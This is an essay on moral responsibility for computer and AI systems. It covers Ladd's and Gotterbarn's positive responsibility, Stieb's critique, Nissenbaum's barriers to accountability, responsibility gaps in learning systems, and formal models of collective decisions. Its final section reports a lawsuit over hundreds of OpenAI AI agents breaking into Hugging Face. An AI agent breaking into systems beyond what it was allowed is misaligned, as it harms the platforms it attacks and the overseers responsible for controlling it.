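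Gotterbarn goes further than Ladd. A plumber owes customers due care, which means doing work that does not injure them. A computing professional, he argues, owes a "higher degree of care", which includes trying to maximize a system's good effects on everyone it affects. In his main example, set in the fictional country of NewLand, a consultant's firm builds a cheaper accounting system for the government. The system passes its acceptance test, but clerks have to jump between several screens to enter a single paper form, and after they complain, the managers return to the expensive old system. Gotterbarn says that the consultant should have met the clerks beforehand and is now obliged to try to persuade senior managers to bring the new system back.

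He looks to professional codes of ethics to express this commitment. Ladd would probably have disagreed with this reliance on codes, because he had described the quest for a code of engineering ethics as "an intellectual and moral confusion".

### Stieb's critique

In *A critique of positive responsibility in computing*, James Stieb (2008) defends programmers against these demands. He objects that Gotterbarn holds professionals responsible for an open-ended list of "undesirable events" and implies that a true understanding of responsibility would prevent most, if not all, computer disasters. He thinks this makes satisfying social needs mandatory and reduces ethics to a kind of altruism, even though people disagree about what society needs and nobody has the authority to impose their own version. He adds that positive responsibility is hard to apply, doesn't change how people work, and confuses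 two senses of "good" engineering, efficient and moral.

Gotterbarn answered the same year in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2008), rejecting the view Stieb attributed to him. Stieb replied that people still read Gotterbarn and Ladd in this inflated way.

Gotterbarn and Stieb each have a point about preventing disasters. Gotterbarn's 2001 article says that the disasters it opens with "would not have occurred" if practitioners had adopted positive responsibility. That claim covers only a handful of cases, far fewer than Stieb's "most if not all", but it is still too strong. One of the cases, a major American telephone outage in 1991, followed a change to three lines in a program of several million. Nobody tested the change because it seemed insignificant. A conscientious engineer could have made the same judgment, and a rule that every change must be tested would have done more good than a better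 attitude.

The complaint about open-endedness is valid against the duty to maximize good effects. In NewLand, the new system would save taxpayers money, while the old one spares the clerks trouble. A consultant has no special authority to decide between them, and it's hard to say how long he must keep lobbying the managers. But Gotterbarn explicitly adds this duty to positive responsibility. Ladd's duty to have regard for others can also be vague in borderline cases, but the X-ray case isn't one of them, because it's clear without a theory of social needs that a heavy device shouldn't descend on a patient.

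Stieb is also right that inefficient software isn't always immoral, since a clumsy set of screens may just be poor work. That distinction is less of a defense for the launcher's makers, whose product met its efficiency target and killed the people using it. Stieb could perhaps condemn the makers without appealing to altruism, because by self-interest he means something close to Aristotle's idea of a full life lived according to reason and virtue. On that reading, though, he and Gotterbarn disagree less about what the contractor should have done than about why.

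Other writers joined the exchange, including Keith Miller, whose *Critiquing a critique* (2008) used Stieb's objections to raise real questions about bugs and the public good. Chuck Huff argued that Stieb's reading reflected the "moral ecology" of organizations focused narrowly on financial success, and that organizations built around customers or quality have a different one. Stieb denied that anyone could show that one moral ecology was more important than another. Even so, if Huff is right that organizations differ in what they accept as a good reason, his argument counts against Ladd's 1970 claim that all formal organizations follow the same rules.

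Stieb's claim that positive responsibility doesn't change practice is empirical. Gotterbarn's 2001 article offers no evidence against it, because the article describes what went wrong where developers took a narrow view of their work but doesn't compare those developers with others who took a broader view.

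## Who answers for AI systems

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were becoming less likely to answer for the harm that computer systems do. Her reference list includes Ladd's 1989 chapter and Velasquez's argument that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. Some later authors have applied her ideas to AI, and others have reached conclusions close to Ladd's by different reasoning, often without citing him.

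Nissenbaum started from blame, which for Ladd was only the negative side of responsibility. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault, and she called them accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe the four barriers that she thought kept people from stepping forward:

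- *Many hands*: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose fault caused the harm.
- *Bugs*: developers treat software errors as a natural hazard, so nobody seems to be at fault for them.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: people blame the computer and, having found one explanation, stop looking for others.
- *Ownership without liability*: software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their licence terms deny liability for what the products do.

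Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet causes the death but has no intentions. Ladd had made much the same point in 1989.

### Many hands and the Therac-25

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, described the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. The classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose operator had got used to its error messages. Its overdoses contributed to the deaths of three of the six patients who received them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the contributing factors as software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failures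 alone might not have killed anyone. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents in 1993 and concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

That conclusion is troubling only if a single person has to be responsible. Everything on the list is something people did or failed to do, and on Ladd's view the tester and the person who exaggerated the machine's reliability can both be fully responsible. The follow-up is probably the easiest part to judge. A programmer could say he had no idea his error would hurt anyone, but that excuse was much weaker for people who had already received a report of an overdose.

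### Old excuses and machine learning

Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, do not cite Ladd. They argue that all four barriers have grown since 1996 because many systems now learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

With machine learning, one group may choose the data, a second may train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, and a third may monitor it in use. Many developers also start with another company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many people. If the finished system does harm, its developers can blame the company that supplied the model, and that company can reply that it never intended the model for that use. Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can meet.

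They also show how engineers can use statistics as an excuse. Suppose engineers prove that a program for detecting tumours is right 94 percent of the time. When it misses a tumour, they can say it is working as promised. If its accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug. Either way, nobody has to explain why 94 percent was good enough, or why no doctor checked the result. Companies can also make scapegoats of users, as when a carmaker blames drivers for misusing a self-driving feature whose limits it never made clear.

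What developers regard as inevitable can change. Many computer scientists traced unfair discrimination by their models to biased data and looked for training methods that would reduce it, though they could have dismissed it as a bug or an intrinsic feature of machine learning.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that many, if not all, of the people involved could be accountable, which is close to Ladd's view that responsibility is not exclusive. They also favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody proves fault. In Ladd's terms this is negative responsibility, but it might work well on a formal organization because its managers weigh costs.

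### Whether learning systems leave a gap

Nissenbaum thought the barriers hid people who were to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no such person. A *responsibility gap*, in this sense, is a case in which harm occurs and no one meets the conditions for being responsible for it.

Matthias ties responsibility to control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what to expect. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

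A learning machine disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted the delay. The engineers also could not have removed all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that people must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face cases in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

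Matthias does not cite Ladd, whose presumption that someone is responsible suggests the opposite conclusion. Matthias asks who controlled this particular delay. Ladd could also ask who installed a lift that was bound to strand somebody eventually, and whether they gave passengers a way to override it. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground isn't excused because he can't predict which child it will bite. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, but he calls this "a different point", while Ladd would consider it the main one.

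Another of Matthias's examples fits Ladd's account even better. In it, a program diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm, since he made the less dangerous kind of error more likely and could do no better. The programmer may well deserve no blame, but he decided which patients would bear the errors, and someone else decided to use the program where no expert could check it. On Ladd's account, both should care what happens to a healthy patient who gets a frightening diagnosis.

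Matthias's case is harder to answer when everyone has taken reasonable care and the machine still does harm. He points out that society already accepts accidents without a culprit, such as the loss of a Mars vehicle that a technician was steering through a sandstorm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and people tolerate this if the builders made the risk as low as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. If someone does settle it, some harms will probably be ones for which nobody deserves blame. Ladd can accept that, since positive responsibility would remain.

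Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies, like learning machines, can leave nobody to blame, and they describe such organizations with the phrase "no soul to blame and no body to kick". Ladd had likened organizations to computers to deny that either could be responsible. In 2021, Christian List used the comparison to argue that some AI systems, like some corporations, might qualify as responsible moral agents. Anyone who accepts corporate moral agency has some reason to take List's suggestion seriously, since they can't treat the lack of a human mind as a decisive objection.

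### Failing to see a responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in *culpability*, or blame. The second is a gap in *moral accountability*, which arises when people can't explain their decisions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. The third is a gap in *public accountability*, which arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. Officials who once dealt with people directly have lost much of their discretion to programmers and data analysts, some of them at private firms. In the benefits office, for instance, a programmer the claimants will never meet may have decided what happens when a form is missing.

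The fourth, the *active responsibility gap*, comes closest to Ladd. It is the risk that people who design or use AI are unaware of their obligations to others, or are unable or unmotivated to meet them. One example is a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harm to users' privacy isn't her job. Another is a soldier who knows that he must use an AI weapon lawfully but lacks the training to do so, or can't resist pressure from his superiors.

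Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had addressed this gap as such. They do not cite Ladd, whose idea of positive responsibility covers much the same duty. But the word "gap" fits his account badly, because the manager who thinks privacy isn't her job still has the responsibility without knowing it. Ladd's 1970 article suggests that she may have got this view of her job from the company's ideal of rationality.

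David Widder and Dawn Nafus found a similar attitude when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities for a study published in 2023. The engineers often didn't think they had the power, ability or responsibility to address the questions in guidelines for responsible AI. Because they built systems from modules that other people had made, they tended to think some of this work belonged to whoever came before or after them. The interviews suggest that Gotterbarn's complaint about narrowly defined jobs still applied to at least some AI developers, though they can't show how common the attitude is or how much harm it causes.

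### Gap and diffusion as formal properties

Logicians have defined responsibility gaps and diffusion of responsibility more exactly, for decisions that several people or machines make together. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some step on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if no agent is responsible in this sense. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, add that there is diffusion of responsibility if two or more agents are responsible for an undesirable outcome.

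Naumov and Tao illustrate the definition with the launch of American nuclear missiles. The president must first give the order. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

| What happens | Outcome | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The president gives no order | No launch | Nobody |
| The president gives the order, but at least one officer does not turn the key | No launch | Nobody |
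| The president gives the order and both officers turn their keys | Launch | The president and both officers |

Any one of the three could have stopped the launch, so all are responsible for it. But none could have guaranteed a launch, because each depended on the others. So if the country is under attack and the president decides not to strike back, the definition makes nobody responsible for the lack of a response.

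That result seems odd, because the president made the decision. Naumov and Tao acknowledge that the president would be responsible in another sense, for having seen to it that no strike took place. Their own definition comes from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 to argue against it, and even its supporters need not agree that "could have done otherwise" means having the power to prevent the outcome on one's own.

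Ladd's account also gives weight to power, but it doesn't require the power to prevent a harm alone. Jiang and Naumov describe a prisoner who will be executed unless both a clemency board and the governor support his petition. Neither does, and he later turns out to have been innocent. By their definition there is a responsibility gap, since neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone. Ladd could say that both were responsible, because each could have supported the petition and tried to persuade the other.

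Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure with two possible outcomes has no responsibility gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some step one agent can guarantee either outcome. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean is responsible for the result because the dean could have settled the question either way. The same would be true if the dean passed the question to a computer program. Their result matches Ladd's view of delegation on this point.

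Jiang and Naumov also regard diffusion as a defect. In their example, two factories each pollute a river, killing fish that would have survived if either had stopped. Both are responsible, and each may blame the other in a "circle of blame". But if responsibility isn't exclusive, it is correct to hold both responsible, and neither has an excuse. The problem is how the factories' managers are likely to behave.

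Removing diffusion can also make matters worse. If the missile procedure let the president launch without the officers, exactly one person would be responsible for a launch, but the two officers could no longer stop a mistaken one. Jiang and Naumov prove that testing a procedure for gaps or diffusion is computationally hard, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order.

### Whether people let delegators off

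After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people really do escape blame by using a machine.

They ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or another set would determine a different participant's bonus. For 76 of them the other answers came from another person, and for 73 they came from an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The participants who stood to receive the bonus could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, and stated in advance what they would do in each case.

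When the chosen answer was wrong, people gave an average of 8.53 units to decision-makers who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to those who had delegated to the algorithm (p = 0.041). Delegating to another person made little difference, with averages of 7.29 and 8.26 (p = 0.559). When the answer was right, delegating had no significant effect in either group.

This is weak evidence that machines make good scapegoats. The difference was about 44 cents, and even the people whose choices led to failure received a reward on average. Feier and colleagues tested the effect of delegation separately in each group, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. Participants also didn't seem to exploit the effect. Although 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, that difference could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues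 cite Nissenbaum but not Ladd. Their experiment measured whom people reward, so even a much larger effect would not show that the delegators were less responsible.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued over a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", a placeholder for parties whom the state may identify later. It names no executive or engineer, whereas Florida had sued both the company and its chief executive in June over the safety of ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's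 lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable in light of OpenAI's decision" to test dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Ladd was writing about the computers of the 1980s and about moral responsibility, not legal liability, so applying his work to the case is only an illustration. He would presumably agree with the state's lawyers that the agents' behaviour doesn't excuse anyone. But he would also want to know which people made the decision that the lawyers attribute to OpenAI, and what each of them should do now, and a judgment against the two organizations could leave both questions open.
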